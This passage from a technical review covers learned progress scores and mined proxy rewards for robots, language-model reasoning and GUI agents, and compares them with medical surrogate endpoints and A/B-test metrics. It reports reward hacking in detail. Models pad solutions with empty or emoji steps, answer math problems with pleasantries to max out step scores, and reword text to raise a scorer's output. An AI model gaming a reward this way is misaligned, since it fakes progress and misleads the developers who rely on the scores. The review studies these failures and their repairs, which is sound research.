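
| System | Reward from the score | True success signal |
|---|---|---|
| SOLE-R1 | Level | None |
| Rank2Reward | Level, plus the classifier | None |
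| PROGRESSOR | Level, minus a penalty for uncertainty | None |
| TimeRewarder | Difference between neighboring frames | Yes |
| PRIME | Reduction in remaining distance | Yes |
| ProgAgent | Discounted difference | None in its formulas |

In the corridor, a level reward made the agent wait one cell short of the goal, because reaching the goal ended the episode and stopped the rewards. This doesn't happen if the episode continues after success, because an agent that stayed forever in cell ten, the goal, would collect 100, compared with 90 in cell nine. Schroeder and colleagues used 20-step episodes on the real robot and found that the plain level reward worked well enough that they didn't need potential-based shaping.

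A level reward gives a robot more reason to stop at partial progress, though. If hovering over a handle scores 60%, a level reward gives the robot that 60% at every step it hovers, while a difference reward would give it only once. The robot risks losing this repeated reward if it tries to pull the handle.

Tan and colleagues make the strongest theoretical claim in this group. Their system, ProgAgent, uses a progress score Φ much like PROGRESSOR's and pays

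r_t = γΦ(o_t) − Φ(o_{t−1}).

These papers cite the shaping theorem as a guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but that guarantee is meaningful only with a separate task reward.

One can test the claim by comparing two 100-step attempts that start from the same picture, where Φ is zero. In one, the robot opens a drawer and the final picture scores 0.95. In the other, it blocks the camera and the final picture scores 0.97. With γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards add up to 0.99¹⁰⁰ times the final score, which is 0.348 for opening the drawer and 0.355 for blocking the camera, so blocking the camera gets the higher total. If Φ were zero at the end, as the theorem requires, both totals would be zero. The formula doesn't protect the intended behavior in either case.

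ProgAgent also keeps retraining Φ while the robot learns, which can break the cancellation behind the theorem. The cancellation works only if the number added on entering a state equals the number subtracted on leaving it. Suppose a robot moves from a state that scores 0.5 to one that scores 0.6, earning 0.1, and an update then lowers the second score to 0.4. Going back earns another 0.1. Ignoring the discount, the robot has gained 0.2 by returning to where it started.

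ProgAgent's own experiments are also hard to reconcile with the guarantee. The system includes a form of push-back, which pulls the scores of the robot's own frames toward zero. Removing it lowered success substantially, which Tan and colleagues attribute to faulty scores that misled the robot and encouraged reward hacking. Under the theorem, a bad potential could slow learning, but it couldn't make reward hacking the best policy. Tan and colleagues also present a graph of Φ for a successful and a failed attempt as evidence that the score is sound, but much of the accompanying text describes what the curves "are expected to" look like.

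ProgAgent still came first on all three robot tasks in its main comparison, with success rates from 72.6% to 98.8%. But like the other systems, it depends on how good the learned score is, and the theorem does not protect it from a poor one.

### A failing robot and a failing score

"Failure" can refer to the robot or to the score. Liang and colleagues show this with a video of a robot dropping a marker on its way to a pen holder. Robometer's score falls, as it should, so only the robot has failed. RoboReward's score stays high, so the score has failed too, and a robot trained on it would learn that dropping the marker is fine.

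Liang and colleagues also tested Robometer as a failure alarm on 100 attempts across seven tasks. Of those attempts, 70 had failed. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that are detected. Robometer averaged 0.81, RoboReward 0.74 and GPT-5 mini 0.33. Robometer's score is less impressive because so many of the attempts failed. If F1 was calculated for detecting failures, an alarm that went off on every attempt would be correct 70% of the time and miss no failures, which gives an F1 of 0.82 over all 100 attempts together.

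A model that detects failures very well may still make a poor reward. The robots in this test weren't trained to raise their Robometer scores, so they failed in ordinary ways, such as spilling, dropping things or getting stuck. Training on the score reinforces whatever behavior raises it, so if Robometer recognizes 99 kinds of failure but misses one, training can lead the robot to that one.

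## Language models: progress scores for reasoning steps and computer tasks

A language model that solves a math problem or books a flight leaves a written record of every step, so a progress estimator can work from text instead of camera images. The simplest reward depends only on the final outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

This verdict is a weak training signal for a long task. If a model writes a 20-step solution whose only mistake is in step 18, the verdict is 0, and training makes all 20 steps less likely, including the first 17, which were correct. In another attempt, the model may take ten unhelpful steps and still get the right answer, and training then makes those steps more likely. These errors average out over enough attempts. But if the model fails every time, every attempt scores 0 and training can't favor the better attempts.

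*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical user interfaces (GUIs), notes that success in computer tasks such as multi-step purchases is rare, comes late and is difficult to check automatically.

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step. Some score a step by whether it is correct, and others by whether it brings the solution closer. For example, the step "2 + 2 = 4" is correct in any solution but rarely helps.

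### Counting successful completions

People can label steps by hand, but this is slow and expensive. An automatic method needs only the final answer to each problem. It takes a partial solution, has a model finish it many times, and counts how many completions reach the right answer.

Suppose 3 of 10 completions succeed when started before a step, and 6 of 10 succeed when started after it. The estimated success probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so the step's reward is 0.3. If the next step only repeats what the solution already contains, the probability stays at 0.6 and the reward is 0. If the next step is instead a mistake that lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.5. This is a difference reward, with the probability of success as the progress value.

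Ten completions give a rough estimate. In this example, the standard error of the change is about 0.21, so a measured gain of 0.3 may be mostly luck. Researchers therefore train a network on many such estimates, which smooths out some of the noise and avoids sampling completions for every new step.

### Progress measured by another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for rewarding a step by how much it changes the probability of success, rather than by the probability itself. One reason comes from search, where a program extends several partial solutions and keeps the most promising. Suppose one step lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A program that uses only the resulting probability ranks the first step higher, even though that step made success less likely. If the program adds the change to the resulting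 probability, the totals are 0.50 and 0.70, and it ranks the second step higher.

The probability of success depends on which policy finishes the solution. Using the policy being trained adds nothing, because an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm already calculates how each step changes that policy's chances. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a separate policy, the *prover*, and add its progress scores to the reward for a correct answer.

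Their method credits each step only with its own effect on the prover's chances of success. If it also counted the effects of later steps, the changes would cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and only the final verdict would influence training.

A very weak prover fails from almost everywhere, so its chances hardly change from step to step. A very strong one succeeds from almost everywhere, with the same result. One way to adjust a prover's strength is to let it make K attempts and keep the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the prover always recognizes a correct answer, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows how much a step earns under three such provers:

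| Effect of the step on a single attempt | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rises from 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Success rises from 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The first step stands out under best of 4, but the second is undetectable under best of 32. Setlur and colleagues found that best of 4 worked better than best of 2 or best of 32 in search with a small model. A prover can even be weaker than the model it helps. Their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with one of its own size.

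They tested the method on competition math problems with three sizes of Google's Gemma model. Search with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than using a model that predicts the final verdict to choose among complete solutions, and it used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. In reinforcement learning, adding progress scores raised accuracy by more than 6% over training on the verdict alone and required a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

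When the researchers instead rewarded the level of a strong prover's success probability, the models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve a problem just as well after a rephrasing, so each rephrasing got a high score, even though its progress score would have been about zero.

### Padding the solution

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme version of this behavior in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They had a model complete each partial solution eight times and labeled a step correct if any of the eight completions succeeded. Under this lenient rule, a partial solution with a 10% chance of success passes 57% of the time, and an empty step passes easily if the problem is still solvable after it.

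They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, using the sum of its step scores plus 5 for a correct final answer as the reward. Six empty steps that score 0.95 each are worth 5.7, more than the 5 for a correct answer. The model learned to write many tiny steps, such as "Find known numbers." and "Solve.", and later wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. One of these solutions scored 146.42 in total.

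Before this training, the model solved 24.90% of the test problems. Training on the final answer alone raised this to 30.58%, but adding the step scores lowered it to 11.16% after the first of five passes through the data, and accuracy fell further after that. The model earned more reward by making its attempts longer, as in the Atari games, where a positive reward for every frame favored long episodes.

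Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so an extra step can never add to the total. *Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. This is a progress reward with the sign reversed, so the reward is negative when the score rises.

Delta works because reinforcement learning credits a step with all the rewards from that point on. Suppose the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each of the first two and leaves the third unchanged, so all three get a reward of 0.3. The fourth gets none because the reward for the final answer covers it. The rewards add up to 0.9 from the first step onward, 0.6 from the second and 0.3 from the third. Each total equals the step's own score, so a step gets no credit for the padding that follows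 it. With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.44%, less than one percentage point above training on the final answer alone.

### The sum and the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute such collapses mainly to adding up step scores. They propose valuing a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Every step up to and including that one gets the lowest score as its credit, and later steps get zero.

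Suppose a model restates a problem, makes a plan, miscalculates, and then carries the error through to its answer. The scores in this example are invented, and the credits ignore discounting:

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2. Makes a plan | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3. Miscalculates | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
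| 4. Uses the wrong result | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5. Gives the wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Summing the step scores encourages restating and planning, even though the solution failed. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real training example, and models trained on sums learned to discuss problems without solving them. Using the minimum score discourages every step that led up to the mistake.

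The next table compares this solution with three other responses:

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.8, −0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Wrong solution with five empty steps added | The same, then 0.9 five times | 5.9 | −0.6 |
| A single pleasantry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded wrong solution above the correct one. Taking the minimum removes the incentive to pad, but it ranks the pleasantry first because a response consisting of one harmless step has no weak step to lower its score.

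Both failures occurred in the experiments, which used a process reward model trained on human labels. Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at training step 25. Training on the minimum score remained stable for more than 200 training steps, but at step 270 the model began to answer math problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each reasoning step from the text before it, so its scores can't reflect that nothing will follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this reward hacking in every experiment that relied on step scores alone.

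Combining step scores with checked final answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems helped a great deal. One model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 39.5 on five math tests before training, 49.3 with step scores alone, 48.3 with checked answers to all the problems, and 53.3 with the combination. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so the figure for step scores alone doesn't include the later collapse. Training with step scores took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as training on checked answers.

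Even the mixture failed when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores. The model started to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers stopped rewarding solutions that a program flagged as repetitive, the model repeated itself in different words.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured exploitation of two published process reward models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition, with step scores as the only reward:

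- **Skywork** estimates the chance of success, and the score after the last step served as the reward. It rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.
- **Qwen** looks for the first wrong step, and the lowest step score served as the reward. It reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

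Accuracy was near zero throughout, so it had little room to fall, and a stronger model might have learned some mathematics. The Qwen result is harder to dismiss because a sentence with no mathematics in it got the highest possible score.

Tiwari and colleagues also estimated how much of the increase in Skywork reward came from style. On new problems, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the trained model's solutions without changing their mathematical content lowered the reward to 0.472, so wording accounted for 43% of the increase. The rest doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since the process reward model can also give content too high a score.

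### Milestones from computer logs

Sampling many completions is often impractical for computer tasks, because each one takes time in a real program and many programs can't return to an earlier state. *ProgRM* (2025) instead extracts progress labels from recorded runs. It assumes that the actions successful runs have in common are the ones that matter:

1. Collect successful runs of a task.
2. For each pair of runs, find the longest list of actions that appear in both in the same order, with or without other actions in between. This is their *longest common subsequence*.
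3. Divide its length by the length of the shorter run. Group runs for which this similarity exceeds 0.6.
4. Extract the sequence that the runs in each group share, and call it a *recipe*.
5. Compare any new run, successful or not, with the recipe it matches best. The third action in a four-action recipe gets a progress label of 3/4. An action that isn't in the recipe keeps the label of the last one that was.
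6. Train a network to predict these labels, and reward an agent for the change in predicted progress at each step.

For example, one run might search for an article, type its name, scroll, open it and bookmark it. Another might search, type, open the article, go back, open it again and bookmark it. The recipe is search, type, open, bookmark. Scrolling doesn't raise the label, as it would if the label were based on elapsed time. A failed run that opens the article but never bookmarks it still gets a label of 0.75.

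The researchers tested the method in an app for WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. Before reinforcement learning, their agent imitated successful runs and completed 56.00% of the 150 test tasks. The table compares three rewards. The last uses milestones built into the test environment in place of mined ones:

| Source of the reward | Tasks completed | Failed runs that the reward model judged successful |
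|---|---|---|
| Predicted final verdict | 58.67% | 53% |
| Mined recipes | 59.33% | 18% |
| Built-in milestones | 62.00% | 4% |

The mined labels beat the predicted verdict by one task out of 150, which could easily be chance. The last column is calculated from the error counts in *ProgRM*, which appear to cover each agent's own runs, since they add up to its success rate. The mined labels made the reward model much better at recognizing failure, but they hardly improved the agent's performance on the task. Agents told to give an article a thumbs-up sometimes gave it a thumbs-down, and both the reward model trained on verdicts and the one trained on mined recipes sometimes scored this as a success.

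Grouping lets the method keep a separate recipe for each recorded route if the routes differ enough. If they are too similar, the method merges them and can drop a needed step. Suppose one run fills in a name, then an address, and submits a form, while another fills in the address first. Their longest common subsequence has two actions, the submission and one of the fields. The similarity is 2/3, above the threshold, so the method merges the runs and drops the other field from the recipe. If it drops the address, a run that submits the form without an address gets a progress label of 1.

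Conversely, if every recorded run saves a file through a menu, a faster keyboard shortcut gets no progress label because it matches nothing in the recipe. The trained network also reads the screen, so it might still recognize that the file was saved, but its training labels wouldn't teach it to. An unnecessary step, such as closing a harmless pop-up, also becomes a milestone if every successful run includes it.

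*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also mines milestones from successful runs, but gives more weight to those with stronger evidence linking them to success. The agent attempts each task eight times. Suppose four attempts succeed. All eight pass through the home page, so visiting it doesn't help predict success. If four attempts reach a certain product page and three of those succeed, the page gets extra weight because their success rate is 75%, compared with 50% overall. The method also compares actions taken from the same page and penalizes moves toward "traps", which are states that recur only in failed attempts.

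The table gives success rates on unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and on shopping tasks in WebShop. The baseline scores each action by the remaining distance to a successful ending.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| All milestones weighted equally | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Weighted by success rate and related evidence | 90.9% | 77.2% |
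| Also checked against other actions | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Treating every state on a successful route as progress performed slightly worse than using no milestones. The improvement came from comparing successes with failures, which recordings of successful runs alone don't allow.

MileGPO ignores moves away from a milestone, much like the gains-only reward that kept the corridor agent shuttling. But MileGPO compares each action only with other actions from the same state and doesn't add up these rewards over the run, so going back and forth doesn't accumulate reward.

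### Current uses

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) lists four common uses of step scores: checking individual steps, choosing the best of several answers, guiding a search, and training. For web and computer agents, *PRO-CUA* (2026) finds that earlier work mostly used step scores to choose actions while the agent was running. This doesn't improve the agent itself, and a wrong score can lead directly to a wrong click. *PRO-CUA* trains the agent on the scores instead.

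Developers have had mixed results using step scores in training. Gao and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath, a 2024 model from DeepSeek, used learned rewards. Cheng and colleagues point out that DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in building its reasoning model R1. Step scores are also less established outside mathematics. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that reward models trained for one kind of agent task often fail on others. It derives scores by comparing a model trained with reinforcement learning to a reference version, which avoids training a separate reward model.

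Several recent methods for agents resemble the ones for mathematics. *AgentPRM* (2025) combines the probability of success with the progress between steps. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) divides a run into subgoals before scoring its actions, because the value of a click often depends on what the agent does next.

*ClawGUI* (2026) has a model compare the screen before and after each action to judge whether the action helped, then adds that score to the final verdict. If these scores accumulate over a run without a cap, an agent can increase its reward by taking extra steps that look helpful. *HIPIF* (2026) gives no positive step rewards and penalizes only clear errors, such as repeating an action that has just produced the same result. An agent can't increase its reward by adding steps under this rule, but it also gets no credit for a good step in a run that fails.

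## When a mined proxy tracks what was intended

All seven methods turned experience into a number that a program could optimize. The table compares where each number came from and what happened when a program acted on it.

| Case | Source of the signal | What it measured | Optimizer | What went well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo games | Memory bytes that rose while a person played | Scores and positions, but also timers | Search through button presses | Cleared levels of several games | Jumped into a pit, paused Tetris before losing |
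| NetHack | Time between screens in experts' games | Changes that usually take a while | Reinforcement learning with a task reward | Succeeded where other methods earned nothing | Explored badly when the network could read the turn count |
| Atari games | Rankings of recordings | Good play, but also survival | Reinforcement learning on the learned reward | Beat the best recording in seven of eight games | Rated doing nothing highly |
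| Arrow of time | Order of states under random behavior | Changes that random behavior seldom reverses | Penalty or exploration bonus | Broke fewer vases | Could not distinguish breaking vases from knocking out bricks |
| Curiosity | The agent's own experience | Novelty or surprise | Reinforcement learning, often with no task reward | Explored many games | Kept changing television channels |
| Robots | Videos of tasks | Resemblance to later stages | Reinforcement learning or choice of demonstrations | Learned tasks from the score alone | Hovered near objects, earned credit for misleading views |
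| Language models | Sampled solutions, human labels, computer logs | Correct steps or the chance of success | Search and reinforcement learning | Learned from fewer examples | Wrote empty steps and pleasantries |

### Five conditions

Five conditions explain most of these results. Nobody has tested them across all seven cases, so the best evidence comes from experiments that changed one thing within a single case.

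A proxy works best when doing the task is the easiest way to raise it. The turn-count experiment in NetHack tests this most directly, because almost any key press advances the count. Empty steps in a math solution are just as easy to add. How easily an agent can raise a proxy without doing the task also depends on which actions it has. For example, the television in the maze trapped the curious agent because the agent could change the channel.

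An agent should not be able to gain reward by going in circles. One way to prevent this is to lower the proxy when work is undone. The healing reward in Pokémon Red subtracted nothing for lost health, so an agent could gain reward by repeatedly losing health and healing. A novelty reward never falls, but it still works in many games because it rewards each new place only once. Even a proxy that falls when work is undone can mislead a learner, as when the Pokémon agent came to avoid Pokémon Centers.

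Failures in the data show which quantities separate success from mere activity. Adding comparisons and failed attempts to Robometer's training made it much better at ranking attempts. One clip of an idle player corrected the Seaquest reward. The NetHack network helped even though it learned only from experts' games, but its agents also had a task reward that distinguished success from failure.

The search should also stay near the recorded behavior. Robometer improved a partly competent robot policy, but most robots that started with random movements learned almost nothing from it. Staying close in actions is not enough, because Playfun probably paused Tetris with a button press copied from the player's recording. Staying close also rules out play much better than the recordings, such as that of the best Breakout agent.

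Finally, a signal separate from the proxy should determine when the task is finished. The NetHack agents received a large reward for reaching the goal, and training language models on step scores worked much better when answers to some of the problems were also checked. That signal also needs to be sound, unlike the test for finding the Oracle, which Motif's agents exploited.

### Correlated proxies

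Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks one policy above another when the true reward ranks them the other way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their main result that, on a sufficiently large set of policies, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones and ones equivalent to the true reward. Requiring a proxy to be unhackable is too strict a standard to be of much use. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, knowing that a proxy is hackable isn't enough to determine whether the policy it produces does good or harm.

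In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) judge a proxy against a *reference policy*, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for this proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulator, the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under normal driving. But an agent that controls a few cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

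They also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²].

Each gain is measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's behavior departs from the reference policy's. It is the ratio of the new frequency of each state-action pair to the old one, averaged over the new policy's behavior, minus 1. For example, a policy that keeps only a tenth of the reference behavior does each of those things ten times as often, so χ² = 9.

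The factor √(1 − r²) is 0.436 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.866 for a correlation of 0.5, so the weaker proxy carries about twice the penalty for the same departure. To see what this means in practice, suppose that proxy scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution and that a new policy keeps only the highest-scoring behavior:

| Behavior kept | Proxy gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.5 |
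|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 3.00 | 0.50 | −1.69 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 9.95 | −1.86 | −11.90 |

With a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the true reward, mild selection guarantees an improvement, but strong selection does not. With a correlation of 0.5, even keeping the top half doesn't guarantee an improvement. A negative number is a worst case, and the actual result can be better. If the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, keeping the top 1% improves the true reward by 2.4 standard deviations on average.

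A lemma from Laidlaw and colleagues implies that a stronger correlation allows a stronger guarantee. The guarantee can never exceed (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², which is 0.63√χ² at r = 0.9 and only 0.27√χ² at r = 0.5. The 1/r at the front of the formula makes the reverse look true, and Laidlaw and colleagues at one point write that the bound decreases as r rises.

The bound also covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits, which matters a great deal for mined proxies. In the corridor recordings, the clock and the cell number have a correlation of 1, so the penalty vanishes. But the person in the recordings never waits, so the bound does not apply to an agent that does.

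*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* makes this explicit by training a policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Its bound for the top half at r = 0.9 is slightly better, at 0.46 instead of 0.40. But in states that the reference policy never visits, the worst possible reward is arbitrarily bad.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method that penalizes departures from the reference policy's states and actions. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

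| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty turned a large loss into a gain in every environment. However, these results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and picking the best one requires the true reward, which a designer normally doesn't have.

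Penalizing only unfamiliar *actions*, as language model developers commonly do, did not improve on the reference policy for insulin or lockdowns. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in action, but it eventually moves the patient's glucose level far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement.

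### Why low error on the training data is not enough

A progress estimator can have a low average error on its training data and still produce a bad policy, because large errors on rare cases barely raise the average. An average error of 0.01 is consistent with an error of 10 on a thousandth of the data, and optimizing the policy can make those cases common.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the optimized policy, under a standard way of training language models, as an exponential reweighting of the original one. In the simplest version, each answer's probability is multiplied by e^score and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a learned reward is correct except for one rare trick:

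| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 49.9% | 5.7% |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 2.1% |
| Trick | 0 | 10 | 0.1% | 92.2% |

The average true reward falls from 0.499 to 0.057. With a correct score for the trick, it would have risen to 0.73. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward is 0.84 before training, so the drop is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The loss is 0.88 standard deviations, close to the maximum of 0.89 that their bound allows.

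Collecting more of the same data doesn't always help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly. Fitting it to unlimited data from the original policy gives the best approximation for that policy's answers. Once training changes the answers, a different approximation would fit better, and training may never reach the best policy.

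The damage from strong optimization also depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and examine the goal when the proxy is very high. If both parts are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy. For example, if the two parts are independent and the goal has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy a variance of 1, each extra point of proxy adds about 0.8 points to the expected goal. The correlation between proxy and goal among these high scores still shrinks toward zero, so a vanishing correlation doesn't prove that optimization has stopped helping.

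If extreme discrepancies between the proxy and the goal are more common than extremely high values of the goal, and tend to occur when the goal is low, requiring a higher proxy score can instead reduce the expected value of the goal. In one example, raising the required score tenfold cuts that expected value to about a hundredth of what it was.

Adding up scores over an attempt of unlimited length can easily create extreme discrepancies between the proxy and what was intended, as in the math solutions padded with tiny steps. A cap removes the extremes but not the error, since a sentence with no mathematics in it can still get the maximum score.

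### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take many years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate* instead, such as blood pressure or a heart rhythm. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome, a definition quoted in *Informed decision‐making*. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists his requirements as four criteria:

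1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the true outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect. When it fails, a treatment can improve a marker associated with good health and still harm patients, which is called the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives a well-known example. Patients with irregular rhythms in the lower chambers of the heart die of heart problems more often. A drug that reduced these rhythms was approved, but later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths.

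A drug can improve a marker that is associated with death and still increase deaths. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of patients with the irregular rhythm die, compared with 2% of the others. If half of untreated patients have the rhythm, the death rate among untreated patients is 6%. A drug that reduces the share with the rhythm to 20% should lower the death rate to 3.6%. But if the drug also adds 4 percentage points to every patient's risk of death, the rate is 7.6%, which is higher than without treatment.

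Meeting the fourth criterion in the data doesn't prove that changing the surrogate changes the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criterion ignores causes the surrogate and the outcome share. A marker may also be valid for one treatment but not another. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

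A new policy is like a new treatment chosen because it improves the marker. The fourth criterion then requires that, at a given value of the proxy, the outcome doesn't depend on which policy produced that value. The hypothetical NetHack diver violates this because it was much less likely to win than most people who reached the same dungeon level.

### Metrics mined from product experiments

Online platforms face the same problem. They want to know whether a change will keep people coming back for months, but most of their experiments last a few weeks or less. These experiments, called A/B tests, show the change to a random group of users and compare that group with the rest. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) used 307 past tests of a recommendation system to find short-term metrics that predict the effect on a long-term one.

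They score a metric by how well its *measured* effect tracks the *true* long-term effect across experiments:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal).

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics, noise is the variance of the measurement error, and signal is the variance of the metric's true effects across experiments. Noise falls as the number of users grows, so the best metric depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose metric A has ρ = 0.8 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 15, while metric B has ρ = 0.5 and a ratio of 1. Their qualities are 0.20 and 0.35, so B is better. With 100 times as many users, the noise falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the qualities become 0.75 and 0.50, and A is better.

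Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three metrics, with weights that adapt to the size of the experiment. On held-out tests, the combination reached a quality of 0.302, versus 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single metric. If effects are normally distributed around zero, the probability that the proxy and the true long-term effect have the same sign is 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π. This gives 60% for a quality of 0.302, 67% for 0.5 and 86% for 0.9. The 60% includes experiments whose effects are too small to act on, so decisions based on clear results should be right more often.

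The method assumes that new experiments resemble past ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who generally agreed that such metrics work well only within one class of experiment. One participant described how deliberate optimization makes a metric less predictive. Past tests may show that users who are more active after 7 days are also more active after 60. A team can then raise the 7-day figure by sending everybody a notification every seventh day, but that increase is weak evidence of more activity at day 60.

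Outright reversals seem uncommon. At Netflix, a decision based on two weeks of data would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the known reversals are what one would expect from metrics that reward attention. When Facebook disabled some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then rose above the comparison group's by three months.

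Platforms also tend to stop clearly bad experiments early, so their long-term data contain few large failures. Like recordings of only successful robots, these data provide little evidence about the later effects of bad changes.

### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

Mined proxies have the advantage of needing few resources. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared about 150 ways of judging robot behavior and found that scores become less credible as they require fewer resources and arrive earlier and more often. A person's verdict is closer to what people want, but nobody can give one at every step of a long training run.

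Ranking finished recordings is a comparatively safe use of a mined proxy. Choosing among finished attempts can't create new ways to exploit the proxy, and PRIME's distance labels helped robots a great deal when researchers used them only to choose which recorded steps to imitate. The result that rules out useful unhackable proxies applies to large sets of policies. For a finite set, Skalse and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, there is always a proxy that differs from the true reward but never reverses its ranking. This doesn't show that a mined proxy will have that property.

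Exploration may require even less accuracy, because an exploration bonus only has to bring the agent to places where a better signal can guide it. The NetHack network's predictions were often far off, yet its bonus led agents to goals they otherwise never reached. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that a reward may improve a robot's policy without representing progress faithfully, and that an accurate progress estimator may still be unsuitable for control.

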